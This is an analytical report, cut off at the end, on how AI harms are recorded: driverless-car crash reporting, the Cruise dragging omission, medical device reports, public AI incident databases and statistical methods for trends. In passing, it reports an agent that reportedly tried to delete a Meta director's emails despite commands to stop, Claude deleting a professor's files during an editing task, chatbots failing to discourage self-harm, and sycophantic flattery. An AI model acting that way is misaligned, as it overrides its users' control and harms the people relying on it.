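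These figures could be biased in both directions. According to an IIHS estimate cited by CBT News, people don't report about half of their property-damage crashes and a third of their injury crashes. This makes human drivers look safer than they are, so Waymo's real advantage could be larger. But companies write the narratives that researchers use to judge how serious an ADS crash was, and they leave out details. Jang found 512 crashes where the form named a police agency, and at least 237 of their narratives didn't mention the police. Some ADS crashes may therefore look less serious than they were.

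The injury figure needs more caution, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to get hurt. About half of the driverless vehicles in Jang's data were empty when they crashed. Among fairly serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied vehicles, the driverless figure rose to 44%. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the original 38-point gap.

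None of this seems likely to erase the 68% gap in overall crash rates. The evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers in these cities is strong, but it does not cover companies that keep their mileage private. IIHS concluded that the federal system is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of automated vehicles, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

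### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise sent NHTSA the required one-day report and later the ten-day update. Neither mentioned the dragging, although Cruise employees already knew about it. The omission mattered because another driver had caused the first collision, but the dragging happened when the robotaxi's software made it pull over. Without that detail, the crash looked like bad luck. The full account pointed to a dangerous software flaw, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month to correct it.

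The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to show officials a video of the crash without describing it. Connection problems interfered with the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. The state's Public Utilities Commission later imposed a $112,500 penalty. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to accept closer supervision. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

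The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for General Motors. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more, because it could no longer run a driverless service in its home city. A regulator that can stop a company from operating has more power over it than one that can only fine it.

The case also shows a weakness of mandatory reporting. NHTSA does not verify each report before accepting it, and it told commenters in 2026 that doing so would delay important information. It relies on police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints to catch omissions. Those sources can catch an omission about a crash on a city street, with witnesses and a video, but they would be less likely to catch one about an AI system if the only record of the incident is on the company's own servers.

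### Medical devices: few reports from most products

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The device rules cover some near misses, which the car rules do not. Hospitals also have reporting duties, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience.

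In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) searched this database for reports about 823 devices that use AI and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Nearly all the reports concerned fewer than five products, including a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The great majority of the devices had no reports.

This doesn't show that those devices never harmed anyone. Some may have had few users, and others may have made mistakes that nobody traced back to them. A report about an AI-enabled device also may not concern the AI, since a glucose monitor can fail because of a faulty test strip. Babic and colleagues found that reports often lacked basic information and that the categories for describing an event fit AI poorly.

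The form works best when something has visibly broken. Reporters use it to classify an event as a death, an injury or a malfunction, and FDA rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. That definition clearly covers a cracked catheter but may not cover a wrong prediction.

Suppose a hospital uses software that looks for strokes on brain scans, and the software found 90% of strokes in the tests that the FDA reviewed. Doctors expect it to miss about one stroke in ten, so they have little reason to call a miss a malfunction. Now suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from those the software was trained on, and the detection rate falls to 75%. Each missed stroke still looks like the earlier ones, so doctors still have little reason to call it a malfunction.

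Babic and colleagues discuss this kind of problem, in which the data a model receives come to differ from its training data. They also discuss changes in the relationship between symptoms and disease, which can make a once-accurate model outdated. A form about a single patient is unlikely to reveal either problem. The hospital or the manufacturer would have to compare the software's results with the final diagnoses of many patients, including patients for whom nobody suspected an error.

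## What do public databases of AI incidents contain, and what do they miss?

The public learns about harm from AI products other than cars and medical devices mainly from the news. When the AI Incident Database began, no law required companies to report AI incidents, so its founders started with notorious cases. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC rely on people to pick incidents out of the news, while the OECD's monitor uses software. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries.

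### How the records are made

Anyone can submit a news article or other public document to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and an editor reviews it before adding it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the database as it stood in March 2025, when it held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents. The incident with the most reports had 58. Most contributors had submitted a single report, while a handful had submitted hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. The contents therefore depend a good deal on what a few people choose to look for.

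The AI Incident Database has grown quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, whereas the annual figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. Editors added 101 incidents from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026), according to *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly review by the database's lead editor. By mid-November the incident numbers on the database's home page had reached 1,828, about 210 more than at the end of July. The quarterly figures count incidents by when an editor added them, which can be years after they happened. One entry from mid-2026 concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021.

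AIAAIC also filters submissions from the public. Richards and colleagues wrote in 2025 that both AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database contained hundreds of incidents, mainly from news and trade media. They studied only the latter because its data were easier to analyse, but considered it representative of the core data in both.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software that takes articles in many languages from a news service called Event Registry. For each event, the software writes a summary and a reason for labelling it an incident or a hazard. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, up from about 17,629 in mid-September and roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI reports that monthly incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026. The OECD says incidents and hazards have nevertheless fallen as a share of all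 AI news.

The monitor is larger partly because its definition of a hazard lets in a great deal. Of ten entries dated November 10, 2026, the software labelled four as hazards:

- Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed US ban on Chinese data centre components
- Western concern about China's automated ports
- an ombudsman's objection to a proposed Bulgarian law on disability reviews
- a forecast that AI could cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years

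None of these stories describes an AI system that nearly hurt someone, so they have little in common with the near misses that pilots report to NASA. They may still matter to a policymaker. The labels can also be inconsistent. One summary mentions "significant financial fraud" by hackers in Hyderabad who used AI agents, yet the software labeled the event a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred.

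MIT's tracker draws all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model has classified 1,600 entries from the database by risk, cause, severity and other features. The database itself hosts several classification schemes, because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the schemes covered every incident.

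MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of how reliable the tracker's labels are. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents and then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight language models with the agreed answers. Before their discussion, the reviewers had often disagreed about how severe the harm was, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

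Several models did at least as well as the reviewers on severity, but four of the eight did worse than chance at assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels. After the researchers clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five schemes. But they had based the clarifications on mistakes in those same ten incidents, so the model might do worse on new ones. The severity ratings need the most caution, since even two experts agreed only weakly about them.

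### Which harms fill the records

Deliberate misuse makes up a large and growing part of the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 57% of incidents from 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% across all years. These figures come from an earlier version of the tracker, which covered about 1,200 incidents. Of the 426 incidents attributed to malicious actors, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

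The share of incidents in this fraud category rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The second share could have fallen even if AI systems failed just as often, because a surge in scam reports would reduce every other category's share. Systems that generate images, voices or video account for around half of the reported incidents.

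Atherton sorted the 148 incidents that editors added from May to July 2026 into ten groups:

| Group | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | 18% |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 | 17% |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 | 13% |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 12% |
| Sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery | 12 | 8% |
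| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 8% |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | 7% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 7% |
| Public-sector power and civil rights | 8 | 5% |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | 3% |

Atherton's 18% for scams is lower than the tracker's 57%, partly because the tracker's category is much broader. Atherton's groups for scams, political influence and sexual imagery together make up 43%.

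The editors' choice of research topics also affects these shares. Fourteen of the 25 incidents in the political group concern Kosovo. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, then worked backwards through the local coverage. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The entries also vary widely in scale. One incident in the AI Incident Database is a romance scam that allegedly used voice-cloning technology to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). Prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over it in September 2026. Another incident involves a Florida couple whose puppy had gone missing. Scammers reportedly sent them an AI-generated image of the puppy to get money, supposedly for a vet.

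Several of the sexual deepfake incidents happened at schools. In Tasmania, for example, students reportedly created pornographic images of female classmates. The chatbot cases often rely on a bereaved family's account. One entry in the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene when he expressed suicidal intent.

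Only two of the 148 incidents are wrongful arrests after facial recognition. One is the Maryland case from 2021. In the other, Florida police reportedly arrested a commercial crab fisherman in August 2024 after a false match.

Errors by AI agents vary widely in their consequences. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor listed a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and the syllabus of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a routine editing task. The monitor's software classified this as an incident, but it was close to a near miss because the files could be recovered. Atherton's batch includes an agent called OpenClaw that reportedly tried to delete the emails of an AI alignment director at Meta despite commands to stop. That batch leaves out several agent incidents that came to light near the end of July, after it had closed.

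### What researchers have learned from the records

Richards and colleagues studied who responds after an AI system causes harm. They sorted all 962 incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. They then looked closely at the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged a public response, such as a company's statement about what went wrong. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, and by the time of the study only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had one tagged.

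The study did not find more accountability when the responsible company was publicly known. Many incidents led to few or no formal responses even though a big technology company had both built and deployed the system. The strongest demands for action, including new laws, followed incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of which involved deepfakes. When there was a response, harmed organisations tended to get a more substantial one than individual users did, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post.

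The difference between organisations and individuals is tentative because it rests on a few dozen cases. The study is also better evidence of what companies say in public than of what they do, since a company with no recorded response may have compensated someone privately or fixed a flaw without announcing it.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares 2,863 risks from model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, with the harms in the AI Incident Database. It also compares them with the MIT Risk Repository, which collects risks that researchers have identified. Developers tended to list technical risks, such as a model's limitations, safety issues and bias. Both developers and researchers gave less attention to harms that depend on unpredictable human behaviour, such as fraud. For example, someone who builds a voice generator may test how natural it sounds and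 never think of a fake kidnapping call, but the database includes a case in which scammers used a cloned voice to make such a call to a mother in California.

This is a useful warning for developers, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. A celebrity deepfake is more likely to make the news than a slightly biased hiring model, so the database probably overstates the share of harm that comes from deliberate misuse.

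Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents, and two classification schemes that others had applied to them, to find out what makes incidents hard to index. They concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable because certain kinds of incident are structurally ambiguous, and they proposed ways to make the records more robust to it. One scheme in the database already marks each label as "known" or "potential", so researchers can leave out guesses about why a system failed, though in many cases that may leave very little information.

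### What the news leaves out

Driverless cars are one of the few cases where a news-based record can be checked against a mandatory one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025. Under the federal reporting order, companies reported about 1,500 crashes in four years. The two records define incidents differently, but the news-based one clearly contains only a small part of the crashes, since few journalists would write about minor ones.

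In the same data, reports came an average of 170 days after the event, so incident counts for recent months will tend to be too low until the late reports arrive.

The database can also influence the news on which it depends. In early 2026 it published a blog post in which Atherton wrote that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a story on the "industrial scale" of deepfake fraud and attributed the finding to a "study". Abraham and colleagues, who describe the episode, see it as a sign of how much the public wants such assessments. It is also a reason to check whether striking claims about AI incidents come from measurement or from an editor's impression.

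Language is another source of bias. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. Editors can correct this one country at a time, as Atherton did for Kosovo, but differences between countries then partly reflect which ones the editors have reached. The OECD's software does better, with entries for two days in November 2026 that include stories from Serbia, Turkey, Bulgaria and South Korea, but it still cannot find incidents that the local press did not cover.

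The OECD's wider search also brings in more duplicates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a search for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many entries repeated the same case, and others were composite stories about chatbots' tendency to give bad responses. After the researchers removed both kinds, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

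Composite stories caused a different problem in the AI Incident Database, which had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were about individuals, while three described safety tests of chatbots and three were composites. One composite was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. When a language model estimated the number of harms in each entry, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two of the composites accounted for nearly all the increase.

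News stories also rarely explain why a system failed. Richards and colleagues contrast them with a 2022 study by Macrae of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, drawing on official investigations of a kind that most AI incidents never receive. The AI Incident Database has tried to add explanations by inviting companies to respond and planning for experts to suggest technical causes. When Richards and colleagues looked, few companies had responded and no incident had an expert's assessment.

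Some harms are too gradual to produce a news event. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that no year in the tracker's data has more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents. The OECD's monitor does list job losses, and the software labelled 850 planned cuts at the airline Qantas an incident. But Qantas was also outsourcing the work to India, and the entry does not separate the jobs lost to AI from the rest.

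Other harms happen in private. A bad conversation with a chatbot usually reaches the news only if someone gets physically hurt, although *A pragmatic classification framework* estimates that US users in distress had millions of such conversations in 2025. Companies also have AI incidents, most of which probably never reach the news. In a survey by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

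### The case for imperfect records

The people who run and use these databases acknowledge most of these gaps. Their main defence is that no other public record covers scams, wrongful arrests, chatbots and robots together. Atherton also argues that the Kosovo entries preserve local reports that would otherwise be hard to find in international news.

*A pragmatic classification framework* adds that the databases provide "a hard lower bound" on harm, because the true amount cannot be smaller than what they have recorded. This holds only if the entries are true and distinct, but the AI Incident Database accepts allegations, and the OECD's monitor contains many duplicates. Researchers can check entries by hand when they study one kind of harm, as they did for self-harm. Checking all 18,935 entries in the OECD's monitor would be hard, so its total is not a reliable minimum.

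Some uses of these databases don't require a reliable count of incidents. Richards and colleagues argue that the AI Incident Database is most valuable as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers react when AI causes harm. They also cite a study of an undergraduate machine learning course in which working with the database improved students' understanding of AI harms and increased their sense of urgency about them. Practitioners can also learn from single entries. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated legal errors. Another firm that reads about this has good reason to check its own filings, however common such errors are.

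## Why do incident counts not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous?

Stanford HAI's yearly totals from the AI Incident Database rose from 149 incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate frontier AI, presents these figures under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". The heading is accurate as long as the stress falls on "documented". The figures do not show that AI has become more dangerous to use, because a count of incidents depends on three things at once:

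**recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting rate**

Exposure is the amount of use that could lead to harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The reporting rate is the share of harmful events that are recorded.

In a hypothetical example, use of a chatbot triples in a year. In that year, its makers halve the risk that a conversation causes harm, and journalists become four times as likely to write about a harmful one.

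| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations per 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Total harmful conversations | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Share that reach the database | 1% | 4% | × 4 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 60 | × 6 |

The database shows a sixfold rise in incidents, although each conversation has become safer and total harm has grown by only 50%. The count could also stay flat while a product became twice as dangerous, if journalists reported half as large a share of its incidents.

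*The Watchtower Imperative* calls the published totals severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to report incidents and the laws set high thresholds for reporting. That is probably right, but it concerns the level of harm, not the trend. If the share of incidents reported is low but constant, the counts still show the trend, but if that share changes, they can distort the trend in either direction.

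Recorded incidents rose 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users rose about sixfold, from 140 million in January 2024 to roughly 850 million in December 2025. If the use of AI in general grew at a similar pace, recorded incidents per use fell. But one chatbot's user numbers are a poor guide to how many people encountered a deepfake or a robotaxi, so the comparison is only a reason to doubt that rising incident counts mean AI is becoming more dangerous, not evidence that it is becoming safer.

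### How much the reporting rate can move

In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Isaak Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six steps. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it. The record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

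Small changes at each step multiply into a large change in the incident count. If the share of events that pass each of six steps rises from 50% to 60%, the share that reach the database rises from 1.6% to 4.7%. The count then roughly triples without any change in the amount of harm.

Companies' disclosures show how quickly attention to AI can change. *Whose Risks Count?* examined the risk warnings that 328 companies gave investors in their filings with the US securities regulator. At the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 13% of the companies with a current filing warned of any harm from AI. By the third quarter of 2026, 57% did. Yet only 6% of companies' first warnings about a particular type of harm followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year. Most companies seem to have started warning because AI was being widely discussed. Warnings to investors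 are not incident reports, but the same rise in attention may well have affected journalists and the people who submit articles to incident databases.

Abraham and colleagues tested how closely the AI Incident Database, which is based on news reports, follows a more complete count. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the state registered up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month. The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Because news takes time to appear, they also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was then 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

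California also collects mileage, which allowed the researchers to calculate a rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database's monthly count was almost flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles drifted downwards. The raw count alone would not have revealed this decline, although the decline could easily be chance because there were so few incidents.

### A method for comparing two years

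Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate exposure and harm separately. They take the idea from epidemiology, where a rise in positive tests can mean more infections or just more testing.

The analyst begins by writing a question with four parts, which the framework calls SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
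- **Timeframe:** the period, such as a calendar year

The paper's main example is about conversations between US users and chatbots (the subject) in which the user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm (the opportunity). The question is how many of these conversations in each calendar year involve the chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it (the risk event). A question about teenagers, or about deaths, could have a different answer, and writing the question in this form makes clear which one is being asked.

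Next, the analyst estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence that is available:

1. The analyst reads the number directly from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. No complete source exists, so the analyst combines partial ones.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst declines to answer. This happens when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or when the experts cannot agree.

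A rate is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates used to calculate it. For example, an accurate count of crashes doesn't produce a reliable crash rate if the mileage is a guess.

Finally, the analyst compares how fast harm and exposure grew. If harm grew faster, harm per use went up. The two trends together place the question in one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
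|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: fewer people at risk, but with worse outcomes |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating: safeguards may be working, keep monitoring | Receding: may need no further action |

When the evidence does not show the direction of either trend, the question is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues consider this a valid finding because it shows where better data is needed. A change of less than about 5% also counts as no clear trend.

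Comparing two years is safer than estimating the harm in a single year, because a source that misses most cases can still show the right growth rate if it catches the same share each year. News reports may not show the right rate, since the share of cases they catch can change. In the framework, incident databases therefore mostly serve to set a minimum for the harm, and the main estimate comes from other sources.

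### Chatbots and self-harm

No public source counts the conversations in the self-harm question, so the researchers built an estimate from figures about ChatGPT. The most important one comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The calculation has four steps:

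1. About 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States. The researchers scaled this group up to cover all chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. Over the year, that makes about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
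3. They took the share of poor responses from OpenAI's tests of its default models. It was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update.
4. Multiplying month by month gave about 2.4 million conversations with a poor response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, while their number grew by two-thirds. The framework classifies this as mitigating. But matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12, which might have suggested that chatbots had become six times as dangerous.

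The boldest assumption is that OpenAI's figures apply to every chatbot. Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Companion apps such as Character.AI may well be worse, since their designers want them to be engaging and to agree with users. They are also popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. If none of ChatGPT's rivals, which had roughly a third of the traffic, improved at all, the overall share of poor responses in 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%. That would still be an improvement, but a smaller one than the researchers found.

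The 60% figure is also unreliable. OpenAI tests its models on conversations it selects because they are likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The real number of poor responses was therefore probably much lower than 2.4 million or 4 million. A response counts as poor if it does not fully follow OpenAI's guidelines for such conversations, so a poor response did not necessarily injure anyone.

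There is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. OpenAI estimates that its new safeguards and updated model cut the rate of poor responses to self-harm conversations by 65%, close to the 60% fall (from 20% to 8%) in the researchers' calculation. But clinicians who compared answers to difficult self-harm conversations found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model, while the calculation implies a drop of 87% between the two. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which makes the models.

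Other weaknesses affect the totals more than the share, because they would inflate the counts of good and bad conversations alike. The 0.15% figure dates from October 2025, but the researchers also applied it to 2024. OpenAI says the figure may change materially as its methods improve, because such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement matter. The estimate of 243 million weekly users is almost as high as the same paper's figure for American adults who use the internet at all, 249 million. It probably counts many people two or three times because they use several chatbots.

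The framework compares only whole periods, so it also cannot show that a trend reversed within 2025. The assumed share of poor responses fell from 60% in July to 8% in October, while the number of users less than tripled over the whole year. Under the researchers' assumptions, the monthly number of poor responses therefore fell steeply in the second half of 2025, even though the year's total was higher than in 2024.

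### How sure is "mitigating"?

The researchers judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A program then draws many random values within roughly these margins and classifies each draw. With these inputs, about 82% of the draws come out as mitigating and 14% as escalating.

To make the result more cautious, the framework then subtracts the smaller percentage from the larger, which leaves about 68%. It divides only this amount between the two trajectories and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". The final weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

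The estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest, because the margins of error were rough judgements. The program also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. An error in the number of users would change both estimates by the same factor and leave the share of poor responses unchanged. However, the program's random draws cannot show whether OpenAI's test conversations differ from ordinary ones. It seems fair to conclude that ChatGPT's responses probably improved, and that nobody outside the other companies knows whether theirs did.

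Even if the "mitigating" label were certain, the problem could still be large. A regulator deciding whether a chatbot needs stronger safeguards may care most about the harm per conversation, while a crisis helpline has to plan for the total number of people in trouble. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis would subtract any harm that AI prevents, for instance when a chatbot persuades someone to seek help.

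### Cars, cyberattacks and scams

The framework's most confident result is for driverless cars, where crash reports are mandatory. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the framework gave the mitigating trajectory a weight of 91%. The June 2025 exemption for some minor crashes lowered the reporting rate, which could explain part of the apparent improvement.

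The method mostly fails for deliberate attacks. For a question about AI-enabled cyberattacks, the researchers tried to count how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffered a data breach, using a yearly report by the telecoms company Verizon. Between the two years they compared, breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but breaches at firms known to be this large fell from 117 to 50. The report does not give the size of the firm for most breaches, and the researchers suspect that the fall reflects a change in who supplied Verizon with data.

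No source recorded which of these attacks involved AI. Exposure was even harder to estimate because it would have to include every attempted attack, but attackers do not announce their attempts and large firms tend to deal with failed ones internally. The researchers thought both harm and exposure had probably increased, but they could not tell which had grown faster, so they declined to classify the question.

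For similar reasons, the researchers could not classify deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only the 2025 report had a section on AI, which counted about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned it, so there was no earlier figure for comparison. Many victims may not know that a video was fake, and older surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to a government body or a consumer organisation. The AI Incident Database could not provide a reliable count, because its matching entries for 2025 could describe anything from 23 to 970,166 victims. No one counts the people who see a scam and ignore it. The researchers leaned towards thinking that exposure had grown faster than harm, but considered this too weak a basis for a classification.

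Abraham and colleagues were more willing to draw a conclusion about deepfakes. They measured exposure by the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools. After adjusting for stars and Google searches, they found that deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months. But stars reflect interest among people who might make deepfakes, not the number of people who encounter one. They also caution that their results describe reporting in relation to the availability of tools, rather than the risk per exposure. It seems better not to draw a conclusion about victims from these data.

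### Estimating what two databases both miss

The reporting rate is the hardest of the three factors to observe, because it depends on incidents that no one recorded. Comparing two independent lists of the same kind of event can give an estimate, based on how many events appear on both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and check how many of the animals in a second catch are marked.

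Suppose one database contains 120 incidents from a given year, another contains 90, and 36 appear in both. The second database found 36 of the first one's 120 incidents, or 30%. If it found 30% of all incidents, its 90 entries imply a total of 300. In general, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists and m is the number of matches:

**N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 120 × 90 / 36 = 300**

Together the databases hold 120 + 90 − 36 = 174 different incidents out of an estimated 300, which implies a combined reporting rate of 58%. Neither database has the other 126. Repeating the calculation every year could show whether a rising count came from better reporting.

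Public health researchers use the same method to estimate the number of unrecorded deaths. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* compared official records with church records. It directly calculated how many deaths were missing from both, by multiplying the number found only in one source by the number found only in the other and dividing by the number found in both. In the invented example, this also gives 126 (84 × 54 / 36).

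*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for a valid result. The sources must be independent, so that an event's presence in one does not affect its chance of being in the other. Every event must have the same chance of being found, and researchers must match the records correctly. The population must be closed, with nobody entering or leaving it.

AI incident databases do not meet the first two of these conditions. They draw largely on the news, so an incident that dozens of outlets cover will probably reach both databases, while one covered only by a local paper may reach neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be for independent sources, so the estimated total is too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes a similar link between sources in Norway. When the police and labour inspectors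 learn of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably hears about it too and records it as work-related.

The error can be large. For example, there might be 1,000 incidents, of which 100 made international news and 900 appeared only in local media. If each database finds 80% of the famous incidents and 5% of the local ones, it will have 80 + 45 = 125 entries. The two databases will share about 64 famous incidents but only two local ones. The formula then gives a total of about 240, less than a quarter of the true number, because the large overlap among famous incidents makes both databases look far more complete than they are.

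Mistakes in matching usually raise the estimate instead. If an analyst overlooked 12 of the 36 matches in the earlier example, the estimate would rise from 300 to 450. Matches are easy to miss because two databases may give the same event different titles and dates. To merge three databases into 9,001 incidents, *Whose Risks Count?* first joined records that cited the same article or shared an AI Incident Database number. It then used a language model to compare records with similar wording and dates up to 45 days apart. An analyst who has matched records this carefully can treat the overlap estimate as a rough minimum, but only for incidents that had some chance of reaching the news. The estimate would not include a private conversation that nobody reported.

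With only two lists, researchers cannot test whether the lists are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three. A third database compiled from news stories would add little, because it would probably contain the same widely reported cases. Hospital records or users' complaints to AI companies would be more useful, since they could include cases that journalists never heard about.

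## How can reporting find harms that nobody predicted?

Every method of counting incidents starts from a named harm, such as a crash or a reply that encourages self-harm. Reporting forms and legal thresholds also start from a list of harms that their drafters foresaw. Someone who finds a new kind of harm has to file it under "other", put it in a category that only partly fits, or leave it unreported.

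California's legal definition of a critical safety incident, for example, covers four kinds of event, according to Sidhu and colleagues. These include harm from a catastrophic risk and death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. None of the four includes a chatbot persuading one user that he is a prophet.

Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if incidents were classified by technology using categories from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most current incidents would fall under "other". Adding new categories would help, but it makes the figures harder to compare with earlier years.

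### How chatbot delusions came to light

In 2025 there were many accounts of people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. The main suspect is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Different groups recorded the problem at different times:

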